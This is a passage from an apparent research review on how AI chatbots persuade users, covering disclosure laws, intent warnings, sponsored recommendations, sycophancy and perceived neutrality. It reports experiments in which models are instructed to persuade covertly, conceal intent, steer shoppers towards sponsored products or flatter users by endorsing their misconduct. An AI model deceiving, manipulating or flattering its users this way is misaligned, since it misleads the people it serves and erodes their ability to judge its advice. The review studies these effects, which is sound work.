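European law currently puts more emphasis on telling users that a system is an AI than on telling them its intent. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, two days after their experiment ended. It requires the providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. It doesn't prescribe a design, so a provider could use something less prominent than the card and banner in the experiment. Gallegos and colleagues mention two similar US bills from 2023, one in each chamber of Congress, that called for labels on AI-generated content.

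The identity rule can still be useful because people have reason to want to know whether they are confiding in a person, and a label matters more where they couldn't otherwise tell. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment shows that the rule does little to limit persuasion by a chatbot that everyone already recognises as one. They note that their results don't settle whether labels help with AI-generated content in social media feeds, where the author is often unclear.

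The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, comes closer to intent disclosure. It requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. Advertisers that use personal data to choose who sees an advertisement must also explain their main criteria and reasoning. The regulation does not cover AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending its approach to them. Chatbots would then have to disclose their persuasive purpose and instructions, as well as that they are AI.

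Such a rule would depend on what sponsors chose to report. A campaign could instruct its chatbot to argue for a tax cut but describe its goal as "informing voters about tax". If users believed that description, it would be worse than no disclosure. The researchers therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also warn that people may stop paying attention to intent cards after seeing many of them, which is a common problem with warnings and can't be measured in one short experiment.

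### Why one warning worked and another did little

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the experiment with the sponsored bookshop, found that the intent card halved persuasion, while "Sponsored" labels and an upfront warning made little difference. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found an effect between these two. In that experiment, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold.

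Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources on the opposite political side from their own. A stronger version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from the opposing party. Others read a general notice that AI models can be biased and that companies try to correct this, and a control group read nothing. The stronger partisan warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent and the milder one by 23 percent, both significantly more than the general notice did.

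The experiments used different scales, so the table gives the share of the persuasive effect that each warning removed.

| Warning | Outcome | Reduction in persuasion | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot is an AI | Opinion on a policy | 0% | −20% to 19% |
| Campaign chatbot is an AI, with its goal, method and concealment | Opinion on a policy | 54% | 35% to 73% |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party (stronger version) | Economic belief | 28% | 16% to 40% |
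| Chatbot will promote some books, which carry "Sponsored" labels | Book chosen | 17% | −3% to 36% |

For the bookshop, the persuasive effect is the 34-point gap between the chatbot that promoted sponsored books and the one that only listed them first. The percentages for the bookshop and the campaign chatbot are rough because their intervals ignore the uncertainty in the effect measured without a warning. The bookshop interval is also not adjusted for multiple comparisons, unlike the one given earlier.

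The results contradict each other less than they seem to when each is labeled a success or a failure. But chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 17 versus 54 percent, and the design of the experiments probably explains most of it.

The warnings clearly differed in wording. The intent card described the chatbot as an opponent instructed to change the reader's mind and hide that it was doing so. The bookshop's labels only showed which books were sponsored, so a shopper could read a label and still believe the chatbot's warning that a rival novel was slow.

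Specific wording also seems to matter. In the ChatGPT experiment, telling people which way the model leaned worked better than telling them it might be biased. This may help explain why warnings failed to protect users of the slanted writing assistants, if those warnings were as general as some reports suggest. It doesn't explain the bookshop result, because the labels there showed which books the chatbot was promoting.

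Someone who distrusts a chatbot's case for a policy can keep her original opinion, but most of the book buyers had not started with a choice. A reader who ignored everything the chatbot said about five unfamiliar novels would still have to pick one, and she would have heard the most about the sponsored novel.

A choice between products can hide resistance, too. Suppose the chatbot's description makes a sponsored novel seem 10 points better than its rival, and a warning leads the reader to discount half of that. The novel still seems 5 points better, so she chooses it and the experiment records no resistance. Ratings would have shown the novel's advantage fall by half. Readers who already slightly preferred the rival would switch to it, so a large enough experiment should detect some effect on choices, but probably a smaller one than on ratings. This would fit older research in which sponsorship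 labels affected attitudes more than intentions to buy.

The low stakes in the bookshop may also have mattered. Most buyers preferred a dollar to their book, and warnings about human speakers worked only when people cared about the topic. But the intent card worked in the campaign experiment, where participants rated the importance of their policy at only about 43 out of 100 on average. A warning can therefore work without high stakes, although very low stakes may weaken it.

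The bookshop chatbot could also respond to the disclosure, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, whereas the campaign chatbot had no information about what its users had read. This probably explains only a little of the difference, because the bookshop chatbot's sales tactics were otherwise almost the same with and without labels. Such responses could matter more in commercial products, where a company can adjust its chatbot's instructions until people who see the required warning buy as much as before.

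Researchers could separate these explanations most directly by using the campaign experiment's wording in the bookshop. They could tell some readers that the chatbot had instructions to make them choose the labelled books and play down the others, and have everyone rate all five books before choosing. If the ratings of sponsored books fell but the choices barely changed, the warning would have made people more sceptical without giving them a better way to choose.

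## What makes an assistant look neutral or partisan

Most users never see a description of a chatbot's instructions, so they have to judge its neutrality from its answers. Tone and whether an answer covers more than one side both affect that judgment, but much of it seems to depend on whether the answer agrees with what the user already thinks.

### Flattery and perceived objectivity

People often take a personal dispute to a chatbot because they want an outsider's opinion. According to The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026), one user said in 2023 that the bot's responses were "based on analysis and data, not human emotions". But chatbots are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50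 percent more often than human advisers did.

The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these people to be at fault, but the models cleared them 51 percent of the time. One person had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up.

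Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. They instructed one version to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version were more convinced that they had been right, by about a point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the assistant higher on qualities such as truthfulness and integrity.

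Participants also wrote a few sentences about their impression of the AI. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers used GPT-4o to label whether each reflection called the AI objective, fair or unbiased. Seven percent of people with an agreeable AI described it that way, compared with 8 percent of those with a critical one, a difference that could easily be chance. Some people described the agreeable AI as giving an "honest assessment" or guidance "free from bias".

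Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) summarizes the research as finding that people "couldn't tell the difference between sycophantic and objective responses". But the text analysis shows only that people were about as likely to volunteer that an AI was objective when it took their side as when it took the other side. More than nine in ten people wrote nothing about objectivity, so the analysis doesn't show what they thought about it. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, because the alternative to the sycophantic one was instructed to find fault.

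Steve Rathje and colleagues asked about bias directly in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot told to validate their views, one with a chatbot told to question them, and one with a chatbot given no special instructions. A fourth group talked about cats and dogs. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare as topics, and also tested GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

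People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had instructions about which way to lean. The agreeable chatbots also made people's opinions more extreme and more certain. When the researchers separated facts from validation in the third experiment, they found that one-sided facts had made opinions more extreme, while validation had made the conversation enjoyable. A chatbot could therefore entrench a user's views by choosing which facts to mention, without giving compliments that the user might notice.

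These ratings are hard to explain if people judge neutrality by looking for slant in the text. They fit the earlier finding that people rarely called a slanted writing assistant unbalanced when it agreed with them. Rathje's participants called a critical chatbot biased, whereas Cheng's were no less likely to call one objective. The subject may explain the difference, since people can take criticism as candour in a quarrel with a sister but take it as support for the other side in an argument about gun control.

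### Why agreement looks fair

A confident person could reach this verdict by sound reasoning. Suppose a woman is 90 percent sure of her view on gun control. Before asking a chatbot about it, she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is fair, a 20 percent chance that it is slanted against her side, and a 20 percent chance that it agrees with everyone. A fair chatbot would disagree with her only if she is wrong, which she considers 10 percent likely.

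If the chatbot disagrees with her, Bayes' rule gives a 77 percent chance that it is slanted against her. If it agrees, the chance that it is a flatterer is 27 percent, and the chance that it is fair rises from 60 to 73 percent. So one disagreement is strong evidence of slant, much stronger than one agreement is of flattery. The weakness of this calculation is that it relies on her 90 percent confidence in her own view. Someone on the other side can be just as sure, and the same reasoning will lead them to the opposite verdict about the same answer.

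She could do better by asking again while posing as someone who disagrees with her, since a sycophantic assistant would agree both times. Some models might well fail this test. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, which covers political questions in Brazil, found that sycophantic agreement was widespread but varied between models. One of Meta's Llama models agreed more than 90 percent of the time whatever the user's political profile, while a small Google model agreed less often and its answers depended more on who was asking. Two Brazilians with opposite politics could therefore both be told they were right about welfare and conclude that the assistant was neutral.

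### Tone and two-sided answers

A detached style can make an assistant's approval sound like impartial analysis. Schneier on Security gives the example of a user who asked a model about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model endorsed the deception in careful-sounding language, calling it "unconventional" but attributing it to "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

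Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, draw on the idea that algorithmic advice is a "credence good", meaning that users can't observe its quality directly. They argue, but don't test, that users have to judge it by surface features such as fluent language and a confident tone. They also mention a study in which people rated ChatGPT's replies to 50 newspaper advice-column problems as more balanced than the columnists' own, though they still preferred to take their own problems to a human. ChatGPT's replies differed from the columnists' in content as well as style, so tone may have had little to do with the ratings.

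In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either sided with them or didn't. The experiment varied tone separately, with some replies in GPT-4o's usual style and others in the style of a close friend. The reported estimates imply that siding with people in the usual style raised their trust in the AI's honesty and goodwill by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7. In the friendly style, the gain nearly disappeared.

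The confidence interval for the difference between the two styles is wide, from about 0.1 to 1.2 points, so the difference could be small. But it makes sense if people expect a friend to take their side and see the same support from an impersonal assistant as an impartial finding. If so, flattery should arouse less suspicion when an assistant delivers it in an encyclopaedic tone, although no experiment here has tested that tone.

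Covering both sides is a more obvious sign of balance. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 543 people in China the false claim that pregnant women should not have a flu vaccine, followed by a correction. A one-sided correction presented only evidence of safety. A two-sided correction first acknowledged common worries about the vaccine and then rebutted them. The researchers attributed the correction to the chatbot DeepSeek, to China's National Health Commission or to an unspecified source. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believed the vaccine was safe in pregnancy.

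| Source of the correction | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 5.09 | 5.56 |
| National Health Commission | 5.66 | 5.81 |
| Unspecified | 5.26 | 5.59 |

People who read the two-sided version believed the correct statement more, by an average of 0.31 points (d of about 0.25). Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in this gain between the sources. But the gain was 0.47 points for DeepSeek and 0.15 for the health authority, and with roughly 90 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true difference of 0.8. The experiment therefore can't rule out that chatbots benefit more than other sources from looking balanced. The health authority was more convincing than DeepSeek overall, so an AI label did not make up for the lack of an institution that people hold responsible for its advice.

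A message that raises an objection only to rebut it argues for one conclusion throughout, so it isn't neutral. The technique works just as well when the message serves a sponsor. An assistant could tell a laptop shopper that some buyers worry about the sponsored model's weight, explain why they needn't, and seem more even-handed than if it hadn't mentioned weight.

### The news chatbot with paired viewpoints

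Some chatbots present opposing views without rebutting either. In *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers*, Dolan (2026) describes two studies by Shreya Dubey of the University of Amsterdam and her colleagues, with 235 participants in total. Their chatbot, Infobot, offered eight headlines about climate change. Four reflected mainstream science, and the other four opposed climate action or called climate change a hoax. Participants chose headlines and read short summaries.

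In the first study, 84 Americans who were inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general trusted Infobot more than the 93 who weren't did. They also spent less time on the mainstream summaries than on the alternative ones. But the two groups held similar beliefs about whether humans cause global warming, so a second study compared people by their beliefs about climate conspiracies. The believers again trusted Infobot more, although there were only 23 of them.

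Dubey suggests that the believers found Infobot fair because it gave their views equal standing. This is plausible, but everyone used the same chatbot. The believers might also have trusted a one-sided chatbot more than the other participants would have, so finding out whether the balance mattered would require comparing the two kinds of chatbot.

An even split also favours some readers over others. Four sympathetic headlines out of eight is far more than newspapers usually offer someone who thinks climate change is a hoax, but a reader who accepts the scientific consensus would see fringe claims getting much more space than the evidence warrants. The hoax believers' higher trust could therefore be another case of people finding a source fair when it moves closer to their own position. Dubey warns that "balance" on climate change is not neutral and could legitimise misinformation.

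### What a warning about the other party did

In the ChatGPT experiment described earlier, DiGiuseppe and Robison tried to make an assistant look partisan. They ran the experiment in December 2025 and January 2026 and published it in October 2026.

Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject. These included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen, and that the government should balance its budget as a household does. Ninety-three percent of the people the researchers first surveyed held at least one. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 4, exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT (running GPT-4.1), and then rated their agreement again.

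Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, after the stronger warning that ChatGPT leaned against the participant's party, and by 0.93 points after the milder one. Among participants who had strongly agreed at the start, 34.4 percent of those who saw no warning abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 22.1 percent of those who saw the stronger warning.

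The reduction may be somewhat larger than 28 percent. The experiment included only people who had endorsed a misconception, and some would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If this accounts for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00 point, or 34 percent. A group that rated its beliefs twice without discussing them would show how large this effect is.

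The stronger warning described a slant in the training data, as the milder one did, but also gave facts about Sam Altman's politics. Republicans read that he had donated to Democrats and once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. These facts added only 0.07 points to the reduction, which could be chance. People evidently resist a source they believe is slanted, even when they have been given no reason to think someone is trying to persuade them. The third step of the claim is therefore too narrow, because it makes resistance depend on a perceived motive.

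In Birnbaum and Stegner's terms, people also seem to have given the chatbot less weight overall instead of adjusting for the direction of its slant. Some Republicans in the experiment supported rent control, and ChatGPT argued against it. People would expect a left-leaning chatbot to defend rent control, so its opposition should have been especially convincing. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings still reduced persuasion after accounting for whether a misconception fitted the participant's party.

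### Arguing more

Suspicious people could have stopped paying attention, dismissed what ChatGPT wrote or argued with it. To find out which, the researchers compared 2,010 transcripts. They paired each with 30 others at random and had another language model judge which participant in each pair was more argumentative. They calculated a score for every participant from these judgments, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. They did the same for dismissiveness.

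People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. They showed little sign of being more dismissive, although the dismissiveness scores were less reliable. This pattern resembles the response to the intent card and fits the older research on counterarguing. Because the warned participants kept talking to a source they distrusted, they heard its evidence, which may be one reason their views still shifted by 0.86 points.

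Most of the effect may also have survived because chatbots correct beliefs mainly with facts, as Boissin and colleagues concluded, and a warning about slant doesn't change the facts about tax revenue. If so, an assistant persuades mainly through its arguments and partly through its perceived neutrality, and the 28 percent is a rough estimate of how much persuasiveness it can lose when it no longer seems neutral.

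DiGiuseppe and Robison mention one earlier study on the same question, Goel and colleagues' *Artificial Influence?*, which measured people's beliefs about AI's neutrality without changing them. Its participants were 1,690 Americans with a false or unsupported belief. Those who had a conversation all talked to ChatGPT, but some thought they were talking to an expert or another participant. People who saw AI as more objective were not detectably more persuaded when they knew they were talking to it.

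The two results can both be right. Goel compares people who already differ in how objective they think AI is, and they may differ in other ways that hide the effect. The effect would also be hard to detect if few people hold strong opinions about AI's objectivity. Warning people that ChatGPT opposes their party creates a much bigger contrast, and random assignment makes it likely that the warning caused the change. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's result applies to people who have just heard such a warning, so it doesn't show that ordinary differences in perceived neutrality matter much.

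### Politicians and "woke" AI

Users may soon hear frequent accusations that AI is politically biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that President Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke" and issued an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, blames "woke" training data. Prominent Democrats complain instead that models can reproduce prejudices found in human writing. Left-wing organisers have also started a "QuitGPT" movement in response to political donations by AI companies and their executives.

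Some studies have found that models tend to lean left on American political issues, and others have found gender and racial bias in models' summaries of political news. But users' impressions may not match these findings, since people judge slant partly by their own political views.

After the conversation, participants in the experiment rated ChatGPT's political bias on a five-point scale from strongly right-wing to strongly left-wing. Most people who had seen no warning did not have a strong opinion. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see a bias against their own party, but after a warning the gap was no longer statistically significant, because Democrats had become suspicious too. These ratings probably overstate how biased people found ChatGPT beforehand, because it had just told them over three rounds that they were wrong.

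A real campaign could have a larger effect than one screen of text. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research in which party leaders' opposition to a policy did not make information about it less persuasive. They also cite an experiment on the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, in which a hostile setting reduced the effect of information from 6 percentage points to 3. The researcher created that setting by reinforcing people's party identities and delivering the information rudely. Hostility towards AI companies may therefore matter more than knowing which side they are on. Repeating the accusation could add to the effect, or people could tire of it and ignore it.

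### Suspicion of true and false claims

The participants whom ChatGPT persuaded least kept a belief that most economists consider false. If the same chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, the warning might have protected them. The warning contained no information about whether a particular claim was true, so it could hardly have helped people resist only the false ones.

As an illustration, suppose an average conversation moves people 1.20 points, towards the truth if it is accurate and away from it if it is misleading, and a warning reduces the effect of every conversation by 28 percent. If 90 conversations in 100 are accurate, people move an average of 0.96 points towards the truth without the warning and 0.69 with it. The warning helps only if more than half of the conversations are misleading, or more than a third if a false belief does twice as much harm as a correction does good.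 The same warning could therefore be useful against a propagandist's chatbot but harmful when applied to a generally accurate one.

Distrust of AI doesn't always protect people, even from false claims. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, some of whom read an explanation of why AI-generated content can mislead before they read a misleading article. The explanation lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Readers may have agreed that AI is unreliable without noticing the specific error in the article.

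Accusations of bias are also useful to the people whose claims an assistant corrects. A politician who says that tax cuts pay for themselves doesn't need to refute ChatGPT's evidence if he can persuade his supporters that ChatGPT is biased toward the other party. In the experiment, the stronger warning made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their political and economic opinions (d = −0.20), and slightly reduced their trust in chatbots generally (d = −0.10).

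DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that perceived bias may also influence which model people choose. Someone who decides that ChatGPT opposes her party could switch to an assistant that shares her politics. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots and thought they were unbiased, so she might well see her new assistant as neutral.

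## Whether experience teaches users to question an assistant's motives

People learn to distrust telephone salespeople because a sales pitch follows the friendly greeting every time. The fourth step of the claim is that users of an assistant with a hidden sponsor have no such experience to learn from, so they could use it for years without becoming warier of its motives.

### What a user would have to find out

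Suppose the shopper buys the laptop her assistant recommended, unaware that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation. To hold this against the assistant, she has to discover that the laptop was a poor choice, that she bought it because of the advice, and that the advice was deliberately biased towards the manufacturer.

A user could easily fail to notice that an assistant steered her to a laptop that costs $100 more than an equally good rival. The laptop works well, and she never uses the rival. If she regrets the purchase, she may think she described her needs badly, or remember the choice as her own. If she traces the problem to the assistant, the obvious explanation is that it made a mistake.

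Users mostly learn about an assistant's competence from its mistakes. Seeing mistakes can quickly lower their confidence, as in Dietvorst's experiments, but an honest assistant makes mistakes too. An assistant's motive shows only when its advice keeps favouring the same seller, and one customer rarely sees enough advice to notice the pattern.

Learning from experience whether an assistant is sponsored is slow. Suppose an honest assistant would recommend each of five laptop brands equally often, while a sponsored one would recommend its sponsor 60 percent of the time and each other brand 10 percent. A shopper starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that some brand is paying, but doesn't know which. The first recommendation gives her no evidence of sponsorship, because every brand was equally likely to come up either way. If she gets the same brand a second time, her suspicion should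 rise to about 10 percent, and after four times in a row to 46 percent. If she buys a laptop every four years, getting four recommendations takes twelve years, and the assistant may still be recommending that brand simply because it suits her.

A user could learn faster by checking an assistant's advice elsewhere, but few people seem to do this. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news audiences, only 4 percent of people often or always clicked through from a chatbot to the original sources, compared with 19 percent for search engines, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

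### Advisors that were always wrong

An advisor that is wrong every time should be much easier to learn about than a sponsored one, whose advice is often good. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people learn about an advisor that is always wrong over five conversations.

Participants first answered 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered again. The advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth,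 it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people adopted its answer.

In some groups, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In others they learned nothing.

| Final question | Correct answers shown? | Followed an advisor that had always been right | Followed an advisor that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
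| Participant was unsure (128 people) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant was confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The last two rows come from a single experiment that assigned feedback at random, so differences between participants can't easily explain the result. People who saw the correct answers learned to rely less on the bad advisor, but for those who didn't see them, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference. The final comparison involved only 97 people, so a bad record might still have reduced reliance by as much as about 10 points, but the experiment with unsure participants supports the same conclusion.

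Even with feedback, participants did not fully learn to distrust the advisor. Among unsure participants who had just learned that it was wrong four times in a row, 61 percent still took its advice, compared with about 40 percent who would have switched by chance given how unsure they were.

The participants without feedback had noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, when the advisor disagreed with them during the first four conversations, they adopted its answer 83 percent of the time if it was always right and 53 percent if it was always wrong. But the errors didn't make them trust it less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. If so, a shopper could reject an assistant's odd recommendation and still trust its next one.

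Participants also rated afterwards how likely it was that the advisor's false statements were accidental errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. Those who had seen the always-wrong advisor's errors confirmed rated the two almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. They had two reasons to suspect more than error that an ordinary user doesn't have. The advisor was wrong four times in a row, which would happen only one time in 16 if it were guessing between two answers, and the consent form had mentioned that the study involved some deception.

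Five short conversations in one sitting are a poor substitute for months of use, and participants earned nothing for correct answers. People might learn more when a mistake costs them money. But participants got prompt, unambiguous feedback about a very bad advisor, and most real advice comes with much less feedback than that.

### Human and machine track records

In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a language model, GPT-5, with human participants given the same instructions to persuade. Everyone who received advice also saw the correct answers, and the advisor was right either every time or half the time. No human advisor was always wrong, so the experiment can't show whether people forgive a consistently wrong machine more than a consistently wrong person.

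Across all five conversations, including those in which the advisor agreed with them from the start, people ended up with the model's answer 83 percent of the time and a human advisor's answer 65 percent of the time. On the final question, 90 percent followed a model with a perfect record and 55 percent followed one with a patchy record. For human advisors, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

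The 35-point gap for the model arises partly because people relied on it less after it made errors. In the group whose model later had a patchy record, 74 percent of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation followed its advice. An unplanned comparison suggests that a perfect record raised this figure to 90 percent and a patchy one lowered it to 55 percent. People mostly started out relying on the model and then kept or lost that reliance, which fits the earlier finding that people begin with high expectations of algorithms.

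People gave the model more credit than the human advisors for being right, probably because its arguments were better and not because it was a machine. The researchers called every advisor "an advisor", and 53 percent of the people with a human partner thought it was an AI. Whether they thought so made no detectable difference to how often they followed its advice. The model used mathematics in 59 percent of its conversations, and the humans did so in 13 percent. Even when arguing for the right answer, human advisors made false statements 35 percent of the time, such as that helium lets a balloon "defy gravity". A listener who learns that such an advisor was right has little reason to think it will be right again.

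A sponsor could take advantage of an assistant's good record on unrelated tasks. People who have received excellent advice from it on spreadsheets and recipes may be more willing to follow it when it recommends the sponsor's laptop.

### The same users over time

Studies that follow people for longer have mostly found that their confidence grows. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions and felt closer to it, whichever version they used. They also told it more about themselves. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users in three waves and found that they came to see AI as more reliable, while their trust increasingly depended on whether the question was about accuracy, data safety or ethics.

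These are ratings of usefulness and reliability, and a user can raise them without considering who profits from the advice. The chatbots may also have deserved the confidence. A study would count against the fourth step only if it found that users of a secretly steered assistant become suspicious of its aims, and neither of these studies was designed to test that.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that people came back to AI that performed unreliably if they felt it let them do more. Someone who keeps using an assistant despite its mistakes has more chances to notice a slant, but also gets more practice at overlooking its faults.

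### What the polls have measured

Polls cover many more people than these studies and suggest that opinion is turning against AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026.

| Share of US adults | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |
| Say the people leading AI development don't represent their interests | 37% | 47% |
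| Don't know enough to say whether they do | 54% | 46% |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily life | 44% | 55% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |

The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* gives the 2026 poll's margin of error as 3.3 points, so changes of 10 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance. Trust in AI's information hardly changed, despite the article's headline.

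Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar shift. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, although it had been 40 percent in 2023. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent overall and from 30 to 20 percent among adults under 30.

Neither poll covered whether AI's answers are slanted. Results from polls that did cover bias vary widely with the wording. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which reports on a 2025 survey of many countries, 54 percent trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, compared with 45 percent who trusted other people. In Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral*, from June 2025, 35 percent of Americans called it a neutral tool, 39 percent said it was not, and the rest were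 unsure. In a spring poll by YouGov (2026), 32 percent of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, while 47 percent trusted it to provide accurate information.

The 54 and 32 percent figures come from different countries and different questions, so the drop between them does not establish a trend. In the YouGov survey, more people trusted AI to be accurate than to be unbiased, which is the opposite of what would be expected if people thought of machines mainly as impartial but fallible. But the question about unbiased "decisions" may have made some people think of hiring or sentencing rather than a chatbot's answer.

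People who use chatbots trust them more than people who don't. The Reuters Institute found that 44 percent of people who get news from chatbots trust that news, compared with 17 percent of people who don't use chatbots for news. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation interviewed more than 50 American and Indian AI users in October 2025. The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias, quotes the study as finding that these users generally thought AI's answers were unbiased. Using chatbots may lead people to trust them, or people may use chatbots because they already trust them.

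### Whether knowledge of advertising carries over

Adults already know a lot about advertisers, so they may not need to learn about sponsored chatbots from scratch. They are more likely to have trouble recognising when to use that knowledge. People felt almost as threatened by campaign chatbots that openly tried to persuade them as by human campaigners. However, the readers in the sponsored bookshop mostly didn't notice that the chatbot was selling to them.

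Flattery is a good test because people know it as a sales tactic. Jones and colleagues found that participants were more likely to end up agreeing with the language model when it flattered them in its first message. One would expect the opposite if people treated a chatbot like a car salesperson. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and participants were not buying anything. In the flood-barrier experiment, adding praise and emojis made an assistant less persuasive, possibly because they revealed the intent to persuade. People may enjoy flattery that seems polite and use what they know about it only when it looks like a tactic.

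One small sign of a more general connection is that participants with a more positive attitude to advertising were slightly easier for the model to persuade. However, this link was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of traits tested.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that reminded people AI can have a motive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a language model instructed to change their views. Some first read a short warning that such models can make honest mistakes, can "have motives beyond just providing accurate information", and may present one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48 percent (95% CI 37 to 60).

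In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would argue for. This specific warning worked about as well as the general one. It reduced the change by 3.5 points out of 100, and the general warning reduced it by 3.2. Both estimates are imprecise, so a moderate difference is possible. Still, a few sentences can't have taught anyone much about persuasion, so they probably prompted people to use what they already knew, much as sponsorship labels help adults but barely help children.

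The 48 percent figure needs some caution. Orchinik and Rand also averaged the results in points. Without the warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points, and the warning reduced that change by 2.1 points, or a quarter. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so the size of the effect is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

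### Whether AI literacy helps

Knowing how language models work seems to matter less than keeping their motives in mind. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a model in training. The exercise improved their AI literacy and made them less susceptible to persuasive AI. But their AI literacy scores did not predict how much the AI persuaded them, so the exercise must have worked in some other way. It may have reminded them that people train these systems to produce particular responses.

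Other results also suggest that knowledge is not the main protection. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who said they knew more about AI were more likely to follow the assistant. In Jones and colleagues' study, participants who claimed expertise in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. Teaching users how a model predicts words may therefore protect them less than a habit of asking what an answer has left out.

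Even an accurate lesson can change people's opinion of an assistant without changing what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that agreed with its users about personal matters. Labels that explained the flattery and its effects changed how people saw the AI, but none of the labels made its advice less influential. The paper suggests that the AI's influence may come from making people feel understood, which a label doesn't alter. The result may not apply as well to subjects like zoning policy, where people have less reason to want the chatbot to be right.

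### When warnings become routine

Orchinik and Rand's participants saw their warning only once. If an assistant displayed it every day, people might soon stop reading it. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tests warnings that appear while people use a chatbot, cites evidence that people pay less attention to repeated computer security warnings and follow them less often. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), on an interface that exposes manipulative tactics, also draws on this research, including Anderson and colleagues' *From Warning to Wallpaper*.

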